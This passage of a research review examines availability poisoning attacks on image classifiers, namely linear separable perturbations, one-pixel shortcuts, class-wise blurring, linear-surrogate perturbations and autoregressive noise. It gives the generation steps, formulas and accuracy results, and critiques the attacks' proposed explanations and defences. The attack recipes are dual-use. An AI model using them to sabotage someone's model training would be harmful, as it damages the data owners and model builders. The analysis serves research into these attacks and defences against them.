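1. Divide the image into patches of 8 × 8 pixels. The algorithm uses one more patch than necessary in each direction, giving a 5 × 5 grid, so each perturbation begins as a point with 25 coordinates.
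2. For each image of class $k$, draw a point $g_i$ from a standard Gaussian distribution in 25 dimensions.
3. Multiply the points by a matrix $A_k$ of random numbers, with a new matrix for every class. The points of each class now form a cloud that is stretched in its own directions.
4. Choose an unused corner $c_k$ of a 25-dimensional hypercube and move the cloud so that it is centred there.
5. Expand each coordinate into an 8 × 8 block of equal values, join the blocks into a 40 × 40 pattern, and crop it to 32 × 32.
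6. Scale the pattern down to the L2 budget and add it to the image.

In symbols, the perturbation of image $i$ in class $k$ is

$$\delta_i=\rho\,\frac{U(z_i)}{\|U(z_i)\|_2},\qquad z_i=g_iA_k+c_k,\qquad \rho=\sqrt{3072}\times\frac{6}{255}\approx1.30$$

where $U$ stands for expanding and cropping. If the sides of the hypercube are long enough compared with the spread of the clouds, a flat boundary separates any two classes. The procedure uses the labels and the image size, but no image content, network or loss function. This makes LSP a much purer test of simplicity than optimized noise.

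Sandoval-Segura and colleagues call LSP perturbations nearly identical to Regions-16, which also uses 8 × 8 blocks on CIFAR-10. The main difference is that LSP perturbations vary within a class.

### Results with LSP

After training on LSP images, ResNet-18 had 13.54% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10, compared with 94.69% after training on clean images. Yu and colleagues list 19.93% for error-minimizing noise and 6.25% for adversarial poisoning. These two figures match those in the original papers to the second decimal, so they may have been taken from there and reflect different training routines. The ranking of the three attacks is therefore uncertain, but a difference in training routines is too small to explain the 81-point drop with LSP.

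They then tested four architectures on four datasets, including a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Each cell gives two accuracies on clean test images, in percent, the first after training on clean images and the second after training on LSP images.

| Dataset | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 95.4 → 18.1 | 96.2 → 8.0 | 96.4 → 7.8 | 96.7 → 9.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.3 → 28.3 | 94.7 → 13.5 | 94.8 → 14.9 | 95.0 → 10.6 |
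| CIFAR-100 | 67.5 → 10.9 | 74.8 → 9.0 | 75.2 → 8.4 | 76.5 → 7.6 |
| ImageNet subset | 79.1 → 10.7 | 79.7 → 11.0 | 82.4 → 10.8 | 82.9 → 14.7 |

The attack works in every case, though not completely. On the two datasets with 100 classes, guessing would give 1% accuracy, so accuracies between 7.6% and 14.7% mean the networks learned something useful about the images.

Generating the perturbations took less than three seconds on one processor core, even for the ImageNet subset. On the same machine with a graphics card, error-minimizing noise took about 3,500 seconds for CIFAR-10 and more than 28,000 for the ImageNet subset, and adversarial poisoning took slightly longer.

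Yu and colleagues also tried LSP on face photographs. They trained a network to recognize 10,575 people from the WebFace dataset and perturbed the training images of 50 of them. On clean test images, the network recognized those 50 people 13.6% of the time and the others more than 80% of the time. Huang and colleagues had reported about 16% for error-minimizing noise in the same kind of test, but they needed photographs of 100 additional people to compute the noise. The network had learned to tell thousands of other people apart, so it must have had useful facial features available, yet it still failed on the people whose training images contained a shortcut.

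LSP was less effective in a later test by Liu and colleagues, where a ResNet-18 trained on perturbed CIFAR-10 images reached 23.92% accuracy, about ten points above the original result. They limited the perturbations to an L2 length of 1 and describe this as the original setting, but the original length works out at 1.30. They also lowered the learning rate gradually, whereas Yu and colleagues cut it tenfold at two points. Liu and colleagues' clean baseline was 91.45%.

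The training routine probably explains part of the gap, since Liu and colleagues also measured 24.82% accuracy for error-minimizing noise at its usual budget, five points above its original figure. The smaller LSP budget may well explain the rest. Regions-16, which has almost the same structure, lost much of its effect when its length was halved. The LSP signal depends heavily on colour, and training on grayscale images brings accuracy back to 82.79%.

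### What happens without the patches

Yu and colleagues include an experiment that causes trouble for their own conclusion. They left out the patches, generated points with as many coordinates as an image has values, and reshaped these points directly into perturbations. The rest of the procedure stayed the same, so the perturbations should still be linearly separable by construction. But when ResNet-18 trained on them with random crops and flips, its clean accuracy remained high on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. (The results are curves without exact figures.)

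It is easy to see how patches help against cropping. The usual crop moves the image by up to four pixels in each direction. If it moves the image by $s$ pixels horizontally and $t$ vertically, the fraction of pixels that still line up with their own 8 × 8 block is about

$$\left(1-\frac{|s|}{8}\right)\left(1-\frac{|t|}{8}\right)$$

The average over all 81 possible shifts is 52%. If every pixel value is independent, the pattern lines up with itself only when there is no shift, which happens one time in 81. A classifier that relies on fixed pixel positions would therefore lose nearly all of the signal.

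Cropping can't be the full explanation, however. Class-wise Gaussian noise also has independent pixels, and it reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 18.45% despite crops and flips. With class-wise noise, the network has only ten patterns to recognize in various positions, whereas LSP noise differs from image to image. Removing the patches may also have made the perturbations within a class less alike. When a point is multiplied by a random matrix, the variance of each coordinate grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, but the hypercube stays the same size. Going from 25 coordinates to 3,072 would therefore make the variation between images much larger than the class signal they share, unless Yu and colleagues adjusted for it. The experiment shows that the patched version works and the unpatched one doesn't, but not how much of the difference comes from the blocks themselves.

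Either way, Yu and colleagues overstate their case in calling linear separability a sufficient condition for an attack. If it were sufficient, the unpatched noise would have worked, and so would class-wise Gaussian noise on CIFAR-100, which is certainly linearly separable.

One could rescue the claim by requiring the perturbations to be separable after augmentation, in the form the victim model trains on. This repair is sensible and fits the failed attacks. But the usual test ignores crops, flips and signal strength, so an attacker can't tell from a perfect score whether the noise will work. LSP does establish that a faint synthetic signal with the right spatial structure can be enough for an attack to work, without an optimized surrogate.

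### One pixel per class

Spatial structure need not mean large uniform blocks. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, change a single pixel in each image, at the same position and to the same colour throughout a class. They choose the pixel by searching through the clean images. For class $k$, they consider every position $u$ and every colour $\xi$ whose red, green and blue values are each 0 or 1, and compute

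$$G_k(u,\xi)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[D]}{\mathrm{Var}[D]},\qquad D=\sum_{c=1}^{3}\left|x_c(u)-\xi_c\right|$$

over the images $x$ of that class. The quantity $D$ is the amount by which the pixel would change. A high value of $G_k$ therefore means that the new colour would differ strongly from the original pixel, and by a similar amount in every image. CIFAR-10 images have 1,024 positions and there are eight such colours, so the search covers 8,192 candidates per class and takes about 30 seconds for the whole dataset. With ten classes and eight colours, at least two classes must share a colour, and only the position of the pixel distinguishes their shortcuts.

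ResNet-18 trained on these images reached 15.56% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10, compared with 19.58% for error-minimizing noise in the same experiments. On a 100-class ImageNet subset, its accuracy fell from 76.18% to 9.68%. Changing three pixels per image instead of one lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy to 9.74%.

To check that the network was using the pixel, Wu and colleagues added the perturbations to other training images. The network predicted the perturbation's label 72.43% of the time, compared with 48.97% for a network trained on error-minimizing noise. The first figure may understate the network's reliance on the pixel, because adding the original change in colour to a different image did not reproduce the exact colour the network had learned.

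Augmentations that hide or distort small areas easily disrupt the attack. Cutout, which blanks out a random square, raised clean accuracy to 61.68%, and RandAugment, which applies random distortions, raised it to 71.18%. Adversarial training, in which the network trains on images altered to raise its loss, hardly weakens the attack. With alterations of up to 8/255, accuracy was 11.08%, compared with 83.02% when the same training was used against error-minimizing noise. Alterations that small can hide faint noise over the whole image but not a pixel that has turned pure red.

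This attack can change a single pixel value by as much as 1, about 32 times the usual L-infinity cap of 8/255. Its L2 norm is more ordinary, since changing all three colour values of one pixel gives at most $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73, and noise at 8/255 can reach 1.74. A person who looks closely may still notice a bright dot more easily than faint noise with the same L2 norm.

### A different blur for each class

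A class signal can also come from filtering the image instead of adding a pattern to it. *CUDA* (2023), by Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi, generates a random filter for each class and applies it to every image of that class. The filter blurs the image by replacing each pixel with a weighted combination of the pixels around it. CUDA is class-wise because images in a class share a filter, but the resulting perturbation varies with each image's content.

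A network trained on CUDA images correctly classified 99.91% of CIFAR-10 test images when each was blurred with the filter for its class. On unblurred test images, accuracy was only 24.74% in later tests by Liu and colleagues. The network had evidently learned to recognize the filters. Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024), in *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, found that sharpening CUDA images and filtering their frequencies made them much more useful for training. Much of the content must therefore survive the blur, which suggests that CUDA does not work just by destroying detail the network needs.

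Sadasivan and colleagues also analyse a mixture of Gaussians, a standard simplified model of classification data. Their theorem concerns the Bayes classifier, which makes the fewest errors possible when the distribution of the data is known. It says that class-wise filtering can lower the accuracy of this classifier on clean data. A simple two-class case shows the mechanism. Suppose the labels are $y=\pm1$, clean images follow the first distribution below, and a matrix $A_y$ represents the filter for class $y$:

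$$x\mid y\sim\mathcal{N}(y\mu,\,I),\qquad \tilde{x}=A_yx\sim\mathcal{N}\!\left(yA_y\mu,\;A_yA_y^{\top}\right)$$

On clean data, the classes differ only in their averages, so the best rule looks at the sign of $\mu\cdot x$. On filtered data they also differ in covariance, that is, in how strongly neighbouring pixels vary together. The best rule now compares two scores, one for each class, which contain the terms

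$$-\tfrac12\,x^{\top}\!\left(A_yA_y^{\top}\right)^{-1}x-\log\left|\det A_y\right|$$

These terms measure the amount of fine detail in the image. Their contribution grows with the number of pixels, so in a large image they can outweigh the difference in averages. When they do, the rule assigns clean images of both classes to the class with the weaker blur, because clean images have all their detail. If the classes are equally common, accuracy falls to about 50%, which is chance. The Bayes classifier has no preference for simple features, so even an ideal learner would fail on clean images if it treated the filtered distribution as the real one. This effect is harder to separate from simplicity bias in trained networks, because the blur is both easy to learn and very informative.

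As published, CUDA has no fixed perturbation budget. Liu and colleagues found that it changes CIFAR-10 pixel values by about 21.87/255 on average, well above the usual maximum of 8/255. When they clipped every change to 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained on the result had 87.45% accuracy on clean images, four points below one trained on clean data. The original CUDA is therefore poor evidence that a faint signal is enough for an attack to work. The clipped version is not quite a fair test, because clipping cuts off the largest changes and the result is no longer a true blur. A filter designed to stay within the budget might do better.

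### Perturbations from a linear classifier

Perturbation-induced linearization (PIL), the attack by Liu and colleagues, returns to the usual budget of 8/255. It has a surrogate, unlike LSP, but the surrogate is only a linear classifier. The attacker first trains this classifier, $f$, on clean images and then freezes it. For an image $x$ with label $y$, the attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that minimizes

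$$\lambda\,L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f(\delta),y\big)+(1-\lambda)\,L_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x-\delta),\text{uniform}\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss on the perturbation alone, so it is small when $f$ can predict the label from $\delta$. The second term measures how far the prediction for $x-\delta$ is from giving every class the same probability, so it is small when the altered image has no evidence left that $f$ can use. Liu and colleagues call the first aim shortcut learning and the second semantic obfuscation, and they weight the two terms with $\lambda=0.9$.

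The attacker releases $x-\delta$, not $x+\delta$. The classifier has no constant term, so its scores obey

$$f(x-\delta)=f(x)-f(\delta)$$

Since the classifier assigns $\delta$ to class $y$, subtracting $\delta$ from an image removes evidence for the correct class. In a dog photograph, for example, the subtraction introduces the pattern $-\delta$, which counts against "dog" in a linear model of clean data. A victim trained on many such photographs learns to associate this pattern with "dog", the reverse of the relationship in clean images. Adding $\delta$ instead would strengthen the features that a linear model already uses to recognize dogs, and learning those features could help the victim on clean images.

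The optimization itself is short. The classifier trains for 30 iterations. Each perturbation starts from random values within the budget and takes 30 steps in the direction that lowers the combined loss, according to the sign of the gradient, with clipping to 8/255 after every step. (The paper gives two step sizes, 8/255 in the main text and a tenth of that in the appendix.)

ResNet-18 reached 12.77% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 after training on PIL images, compared with 92.11% after training on clean images. Its accuracy fell from 95.64% to 15.94% on SVHN, from 72.70% to 2.11% on CIFAR-100 and from 66.00% to 2.26% on the ImageNet subset. On CIFAR-100 and the ImageNet subset, the results are much closer to guessing than those of LSP on 100-class data. Generating the CIFAR-10 perturbations took about 40 seconds, compared with 1,650 seconds for error-minimizing noise and 40,140 seconds for targeted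 adversarial poisoning. LSP took only 2.5 seconds.

In a direct comparison that used crops and flips, accuracy was 12.87% with PIL and 23.92% with LSP, but the budgets were unequal. LSP had an L2 length of 1, while a perturbation that uses the full 8/255 at every value has a length of 1.74. PIL's advantage over error-minimizing noise, which left accuracy at 24.82%, is more meaningful because those two methods had the same budget.

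Liu and colleagues also varied $\lambda$ to measure each term's effect. With the obfuscation term alone ($\lambda=0$), clean accuracy was 90.71%, so hiding what a linear classifier can see in the content did little to stop a deep network from learning. With the shortcut term alone ($\lambda=1$), clean accuracy was 13.12%, so adding a label signal is enough to stop it. The obfuscation term mostly makes the attack more consistent across augmentations.

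The shortcut term doesn't contain the image $x$, so at $\lambda=1$ all images in a class have the same objective, and their perturbations differ only because they start from different random values. The perturbations should therefore end up close to one pattern per class. Fitting each perturbation to its own image contributes little to PIL's success in that setting, although it mattered for error-minimizing noise in the swapping experiment of Ren and colleagues.

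PIL can also be seen as adversarial poisoning with a linear surrogate in place of a deep one, because for a linear surrogate with two classes, subtracting the error-minimizing pattern $\epsilon\,y\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ is the same as adding the error-maximizing one. Its results show that an attack can be strong without deep features in the surrogate.

The same relation makes PIL weaker evidence about simplicity than LSP. PIL's patterns come from a classifier trained on real images, so they contain reversed content features as well as a simple class signal. Fowl and colleagues attributed the effect of adversarial poisoning to misleading features of this kind, which could also explain part of PIL's effect. Such features cannot explain the effect of LSP or the Regions patterns, which contain nothing taken from the images.

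## Autoregressive perturbations, which a linear model cannot separate

A linear classifier can separate the perturbations by class in nearly every attack researchers have measured. Autoregressive (AR) noise is the exception, and it is also one of the most damaging attacks. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues introduced it in 2022 and used it a year later as a counterexample to the claim that an attack needs linearly separable noise. Like LSP, it is generated from a formula and contains nothing taken from the images, so misleading content features cannot explain its effect.

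### How AR noise fills an image

In an autoregressive process, each new value is a fixed linear combination of the $p$ values before it, plus a random term:

$$x_t=\beta_1x_{t-1}+\beta_2x_{t-2}+\dots+\beta_px_{t-p}+\varepsilon_t$$

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set the random term $\varepsilon_t$ to zero, so the first $p$ values and the coefficients $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_p$ determine the rest of the sequence exactly. For images, they replace the preceding values with neighbouring pixels, so that eight pixels in a 3 × 3 window determine the ninth, in the bottom right corner. They make the noise for a CIFAR-10 image as follows.

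1. Take an empty grid of 36 × 36 and fill the first two rows and the first two columns with Gaussian random numbers.
2. Place the window in the top left corner and compute its last pixel from the other eight, using the coefficients for the image's class.
3. Slide the window from left to right and from top to bottom until the grid is full.
4. Do the same for the other two colour channels, each with its own coefficients.
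5. Cut off the first four rows and columns, which leaves 32 × 32 pixels.
6. Scale the three channels together to an L2 length of 1 and add them to the image.

The crop removes the random start values and two more rows and columns, which worked best in the paper's trials. Every image gets new start values, so the noise is sample-wise. Images of the same class share only 24 numbers, eight coefficients for each of three channels. In the paper's first listed process, for example, each new pixel is 0.35 times the pixel directly above it, plus 0.27 times the pixel two rows up and one column to the left, plus smaller multiples of the other six.

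### A filter that cancels the noise

The noise looks complicated, but a single small filter can recognize it. For any AR process without a random term, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues prove that there is a filter that gives zero at every position of the noise. The filter consists of the coefficients in reverse order, followed by $-1$. Applied to a window of $p+1$ consecutive values, it gives

$$\beta_px_{t-p}+\dots+\beta_1x_{t-1}-x_t=x_t-x_t=0$$

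because the first $p$ terms are the definition of $x_t$. With a random term in the process, the result would be $-\varepsilon_t$ instead of zero. In two dimensions the filter is a 3 × 3 grid with $-1$ in the bottom right corner, and a convolutional layer does exactly this kind of calculation when it slides a filter over an image.

A one-dimensional example shows how the filters distinguish classes. Suppose class A follows $x_t=0.6x_{t-1}+0.4x_{t-2}$ and starts with 1 and −1. The next two values are $0.6(-1)+0.4(1)=-0.2$ and $0.6(-0.2)+0.4(-1)=-0.52$. Class B follows $x_t=-0.5x_{t-1}+1.5x_{t-2}$. The table shows the results of applying both filters to the two windows of class A's sequence.

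| Window | Class A's filter [0.4, 0.6, −1] | Class B's filter [1.5, −0.5, −1] |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, −0.2 | 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0 | 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 2.2 |
| −1, −0.2, −0.52 | −0.4 − 0.12 + 0.52 = 0 | −1.5 + 0.1 + 0.52 = −0.88 |

The lemma guarantees the zeros in the middle column but doesn't constrain the values in the right-hand one. Another class's filter could also give values close to zero, and then the two classes would be hard to tell apart. In the example, class A's sequence soon settles near −0.43. Each filter's coefficients before the final −1 add up to 1, so both filters give zero on any constant stretch. The response of class B's filter therefore fades from 2.2 and −0.88 to 0.35, −0.14 and so on.

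Sandoval-Segura and colleagues find the coefficients by random search. They draw eight Gaussian numbers and divide them by their sum so that they add up to 1, which makes a stable process more likely and makes the filter ignore uniform areas of an image. They then generate noise from three random starts and discard the candidate if the values diverge. Class B in the example would fail this test, since its values eventually grow by half at every step. Finally, they slide the filters of all the accepted processes over the candidate's noise, set negative responses to zero and add up the rest. They keep the candidate only if the smallest of these totals is at least 10. The appendix describes this procedure, but the main text instead applies the candidate's filter to noise from the processes already accepted.

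The search for ten classes took about 11 hours on one processor. The search for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 used a lower threshold of 3. An attacker has to run the search only once, because the coefficients don't depend on any dataset.

To show that the resulting noise is simple, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues built a network by hand, without training.

1. A convolutional layer applies ten AR filters, one per class, and ReLU sets negative responses to zero.
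2. A pooling layer keeps the largest of the 900 responses from each filter.
3. A linear layer subtracts each of these ten numbers from 1 to give the score for the class.

Given the short sequence above, such a network would assign a score of $1-0=1$ to class A and $1-2.2=-1.2$ to class B. Softmax converts these scores into a 90% probability for class A. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues generated 5,000 single-channel perturbations from each of ten processes, and the network classified all 50,000 correctly. The network's filters contain 90 weights, compared with 30,720 in a linear classifier for CIFAR-10.

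This network sees only noise, however, while a victim sees noise added to an image. For an image $x$ with perturbation $\delta$ and the matching filter $f$ (writing $\star$ for sliding the filter over the image),

$$f\star(x+\delta)=f\star x+f\star\delta=f\star x$$

The response is zero where the image is uniform, as in a clear sky, but it can be large at an edge. Since the pooling layer keeps only the largest response, the hand-built network's output would depend mostly on edges, and the network would probably fail on perturbed photographs. A trained network has to use the signal in some other way, perhaps by relying on the smoother parts of the image.

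Kim and Sandoval-Segura provide good evidence that trained networks can separate autoregressive (AR) perturbations. They trained ResNet-18 on AR images and then added AR noise to the CIFAR-10 test images. Accuracy was 100% when the noise came from the process for the image's own class, 0% when it came from the next class's process, and 10.40% when it came from a random class's process. The noise determined the network's answer essentially every time, regardless of what the photograph showed.

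### Results on ResNet-18

The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy (%) on clean test images after training on perturbed images. The perturbations have an L2 norm of 1, except on STL-10, where the images are larger and the norm is 3.

| Attack | SVHN | STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.40 | 83.65 | 93.62 | 75.30 |
| AR | 6.77 | 11.65 | 11.75 | 4.24 |
| Adversarial poisoning | 80.80 | 17.26 | 16.84 | 4.87 |
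| Error-minimizing noise | 96.82 | 80.71 | 26.94 | 74.58 |

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used the same coefficients for all three ten-class datasets, so noise that has nothing to do with house numbers or photographs ruined training on both. (Their overview table prints the CIFAR-10 figures for the two optimized attacks the other way round. The order here agrees with two of their other tables and with the differences they quote in the text, so the overview table is probably wrong.)

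The comparison somewhat favours AR because it limits the optimized attacks to an L2 norm of 1, whereas their usual budget allows up to 1.74. This may partly explain why error-minimizing noise has no effect here on SVHN and hardly any on CIFAR-100.

A test at the usual budget suggests that AR would stay competitive. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues shrank each AR perturbation until its largest value was 8/255, and ResNet-18 then reached 20.49% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10. This is close to the 19.93% that Huang and colleagues reported for error-minimizing noise, which used the full budget. Kim and Sandoval-Segura found that an average AR perturbation of the normal size has a largest value of 0.09, or about 23/255, so shrinking it to 8/255 would leave an L2 length of roughly 0.35, a fifth of what the budget allows. An attacker cannot easily use the rest, because clipping the large values or keeping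 only the signs would break the linear relation between neighbouring pixels.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also halved the L2 length and added Cutout, CutMix or Mixup to the usual crops and flips. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and divides the label between the two classes in proportion to area. Mixup blends two whole images and their labels in the same proportion. These are the accuracies on clean CIFAR-10, in percent.

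| Attack | L2 length | Crops and flips | With Cutout | With CutMix | With Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 1 | 11.75 | 11.90 | 11.23 | 11.40 |
| AR | 0.5 | 14.28 | 12.36 | 18.02 | 14.59 |
| Adversarial poisoning | 1 | 16.84 | 18.86 | 21.45 | 30.52 |
| Adversarial poisoning | 0.5 | 25.04 | 25.38 | 29.72 | 38.07 |
| Error-minimizing noise | 1 | 26.94 | 29.38 | 25.04 | 43.36 |
| Error-minimizing noise | 0.5 | 48.07 | 44.97 | 53.77 | 53.81 |
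| Regions-16 | 1 | 15.75 | 19.61 | 16.67 | 20.81 |
| Regions-16 | 0.5 | 47.35 | 39.64 | 32.67 | 49.02 |

At full length, none of the three augmentations helps against AR. Halving the length reduces AR's effectiveness by 2.5 points, compared with 21 for error-minimizing noise and almost 32 for Regions-16.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues explain this with the filter lemma. Multiplying the noise by any number $a$ still gives $f\star(a\delta)=a\,(f\star\delta)=0$ for the matching filter, so the noise is as easy to recognize as before. This is correct for the noise alone. But the responses of the other filters shrink with the noise while the image keeps its full strength, so fainter noise must become harder to pick out at some point, although half the length is evidently still enough.

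The lemma also helps explain why the individual augmentations fail. A crop shifts the noise, but each complete 3 × 3 window still satisfies the same equation, whereas LSP loses about half of its alignment under the same crops. A flip reverses the order of the pixels, so the network needs a mirrored copy of each filter. Cutout leaves a uniform square, to which the filters do not respond, and disturbs only the windows that cross its border.

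With Mixup, the noise no longer follows a single process. If an image of class A has weight $\lambda$ and an image of class B has weight $1-\lambda$, class A's filter responds to the blended noise with

$$f_A\star\big(\lambda\delta_A+(1-\lambda)\delta_B\big)=(1-\lambda)\,f_A\star\delta_B$$

The response weakens as the share of class A grows, and the label mixes the two classes in the same proportions, so the noise can predict even the blended label. CutMix works similarly, since the pasted rectangle brings its own noise and the label is weighted by area.

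The result depends little on the training routine. Over nine combinations of optimizer and learning-rate schedule, mean accuracy after training on AR-perturbed data was 12.23%, with a standard deviation of 1.22 points. For class-wise Gaussian noise, the mean was 33.39% and the standard deviation 31.24 points, so that attack worked with some settings and failed with others. AR's weaknesses include adversarial training with large enough perturbations and a sizeable share of clean data in the training set.

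### Why a linear classifier fails

In 2023, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that logistic regression, a linear classifier, fitted only 39.58% of the AR perturbations, a lower score than it got on clean images.

Every pixel of the noise is a linear function of the start values, with no constant term, so reversing the sign of all the start values reverses the sign of the whole perturbation. Gaussian start values are symmetric about zero, so a perturbation $\delta$ and its negative $-\delta$ are equally likely within a class.

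With two classes, a linear classifier without a constant term chooses class A when $w\cdot\delta$ is positive and class B when it is negative. Since $w\cdot(-\delta)=-(w\cdot\delta)$, it always gives $\delta$ and $-\delta$ different labels. If both belong to the same class, it gets exactly one of them right, so on such pairs it does no better than guessing, whatever its weights are.

With more classes, or with a constant term, a linear classifier can do better than chance but still cannot succeed. It divides the space of perturbations into one convex region per class, so that if two points are in a region, the point halfway between them is too. To get both $\delta$ and $-\delta$ right, the region for their class must contain zero, which is halfway between them. Only one region can contain zero. For the other $K-1$ classes, the classifier gets at most one perturbation of each pair right, so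 with equally common classes its expected accuracy on new noise is at most

$$\frac{1}{K}\left(1+\frac{K-1}{2}\right)=\frac{K+1}{2K}$$

This is 75% for two classes, 55% for ten and 50.5% for a hundred. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues rescaled the perturbations to values between 0 and 1 before fitting the classifier. Rescaling moves the halfway point from zero to another fixed value but doesn't change the argument.

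A convolutional network can separate these perturbations because its ReLU and pooling layers are not linear. If the matching filter gives zero for $\delta$, it also gives zero for $-\delta$, and the hand-built network classifies both correctly. The average AR perturbation is zero in every class, so a classifier cannot tell the classes apart by comparing their averages, as it can with error-minimizing noise. The classes differ only in how neighbouring pixels vary together, as they also do when CUDA blurs each class differently.

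Part of the 39.58% is probably overfitting, because it is training accuracy. By a rough calculation, a least-squares classifier could reach about 28% training accuracy on ten classes of random labels by memorization alone. A perturbation's own label would raise its score for that class by about $3072/50000\approx0.061$ (the ratio of dimensions to perturbations), while accidental similarities to other perturbations would typically shift each score by 0.076. Logistic regression may do slightly better or worse.

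The remaining twelve points or so may reflect real differences between the classes. Each channel of a perturbation has 1,024 pixels, and the filter lemma imposes one equation for each of the 900 windows, which leaves 124 free dimensions. The noise of a class therefore lies in a 372-dimensional subspace of the 3,072-dimensional pixel space, and this subspace generally differs between classes. A linear classifier can use this difference to classify one perturbation of a pair correctly more often than chance. Without a test on freshly generated noise, it is uncertain how much each of the two explanations contributes, but the 55% limit rules out linear separability either way.

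A linear classifier also gets nothing from the noise when it trains on the perturbed images themselves. Its accuracy was 53.97% on AR images and 53.94% on clean ones, and the weights it learned looked like those from clean data. Hapuarachchi and Xiong repeated the test with their own logistic regression and obtained 48.75% on AR images and 48.04% on clean ones. (Their model also fitted 99.79% of NTGA images, which supports the high figure of Zhu, Yu and Gao against the low one of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues.)

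### Simplicity relative to the network

AR noise is a counterexample to the claim that an effective attack needs linearly separable perturbations. On CIFAR-100, the expected accuracy of any linear classifier on new AR noise is at most 50.5%, yet AR noise does far more damage than the perfectly separable Gaussian patterns.

The broader shortcut explanation still holds if "simple" means simple for the kind of network under attack. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues conclude much the same and suggest that "simple perturbations" would be a more accurate description than linearly separable ones. The hand-built network's final layer is linear, so AR noise is linearly separable after one layer of convolution, ReLU and pooling, although it isn't in the raw pixels. Yu and colleagues' claim might still hold if it referred to the features that a network can compute in its first layers.

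With this revision, researchers could fit the explanation to any result if they may choose the measure of simplicity after seeing which attacks work. AR mostly avoids this objection, because Sandoval-Segura and colleagues started from the filter argument, built the noise to suit it and then tested whether networks failed. But they have no matching negative case, in which the noise also identifies the class but is hard for a small convolutional network to learn.

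One could easily make such noise from AR perturbations by shuffling the pixels of every perturbation in the same fixed order. This leaves the L2 length and the best possible linear accuracy unchanged but destroys the relation between neighbouring pixels. If AR noise works because it is simple for convolutional networks, the shuffled noise should do far less harm. Neither AR paper reports this experiment. To the surprise of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, AR noise also damages a vision transformer, which has no ordinary convolutional layers. A definition of simplicity tied strictly to convolution would therefore probably be too narrow.

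The hand-built network proves that a few filters are enough to recognize the noise, but nobody trained those filters. It does not establish the stronger claim by Liu and colleagues that AR noise is "favored by CNNs during training", because a network that could represent a simple rule might still learn useful content before finding it.

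## Why an easier feature is learned first

If the shortcut explanation is right, a network should pick up an effective perturbation early in training, before it has learned much about the photographs. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues tested this in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022) by training ResNet-18 for 100 epochs on each of 25 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10.

### Learning speed and clean accuracy

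Nine of the poisons were error-maximizing. Six of these used the usual budget of 8/255 and between 10 and 250 optimization steps. The other three recoloured the whole image, in some cases with warping and added noise. Two poisons were the error-minimizing attacks of Huang and colleagues. The remaining 14 were random class-wise patterns, half made of uniform regions and half of smooth, low-frequency waves.

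To measure roughly how easily the network learned each poison, the group noted the first epoch in which the training loss fell below 0.5. They also recorded peak accuracy, the best accuracy on clean test images at any point in training. Poisons that reached the loss threshold sooner had lower peak accuracy. The table gives peak and final accuracy, in percent, for some of the poisons.

| Poison | Peak | Final |
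|---|---|---|
| Adversarial poisoning, 10 steps | 83.43 | 61.84 |
| Adversarial poisoning, 100 steps | 45.02 | 11.59 |
| Adversarial poisoning, 250 steps | 57.30 | 8.15 |
| Recolouring, warping and noise | 80.31 | 80.00 |
| Error-minimizing, sample-wise | 33.77 | 32.83 |
| Error-minimizing, class-wise | 33.22 | 19.19 |
| One region per class | 75.83 | 74.79 |
| 4 regions | 24.51 | 11.45 |
| 16 regions | 24.54 | 20.32 |
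| 1,024 regions (independent pixels) | 66.58 | 11.64 |
| Low-frequency, 3 × 3 components | 43.36 | 42.71 |
| Low-frequency, 8 × 8 components | 75.96 | 41.54 |

The patterns with 4 and with 1,024 regions both lead to a final accuracy near 11.5%, but with 1,024 regions the network classifies two thirds of clean images correctly at one stage of training.

How often adversarial images fool a trained network is a poor guide to how well they work as poison. The images that combine recolouring, warping and noise fooled four separately trained networks 91% of the time on average, about as often as the 250-step images, yet a network trained on them still reached 80% accuracy.

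The correlation between speed and damage is weaker evidence for the shortcut explanation than the paper's title suggests. It comes from a scatter plot without a reported coefficient, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues call their loss threshold arbitrary. Part of the correlation may also come from measuring speed by training loss, which falls when a network learns content as well as when it learns a shortcut. A network trained on data with an ineffective poison would learn much as it does on clean data, at a moderate speed and with a high peak accuracy. Weak poisons would therefore sit at one end of the plot whether or not speed matters among the strong ones.

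The region patterns don't fit the trend well. The group observed that networks generally learn them faster as the number of regions grows, but peak accuracy is lowest at 4 and 16 regions and then rises to 66.58% as more are added.

The poisons differ in how well they predict the label, as well as in how quickly the network learns them. Each region's three colour values are either 8/255 or −8/255, so only eight colours are possible. With one region per class, at least two of the ten classes must share a colour, and the network needs some image content to tell them apart. That poison does little harm partly because it doesn't fully predict the label. Showing that learning speed itself causes the damage would require varying the speed while keeping the pattern's predictive value fixed.

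### Stopping early

Because accuracy peaks before training ends, a trainer can limit the damage with little extra work by checking accuracy on clean held-out images after every epoch and keeping the best version of the network. With the 250-step poison, the trainer would stop at epoch 8 and get 57.30% instead of 8.15%, which is still far below the usual 94%. Against the four-region pattern, the same defence yields only 24.51%.

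The trainer also needs held-out images that nobody has perturbed. If they were scraped from the same source as the training data, accuracy on them would rise to nearly 100% as the network learned the shortcut, and the trainer would see no sign of a problem. Accuracy rose this way for error-minimizing noise in tests by Zhu, Yu and Gao.

The rise and fall under adversarial poisoning implies that the network had some usable content features at epoch 8, so the claim that "the network learns the noise instead of the content" can't be literally true throughout training for this attack.

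### A model with two features

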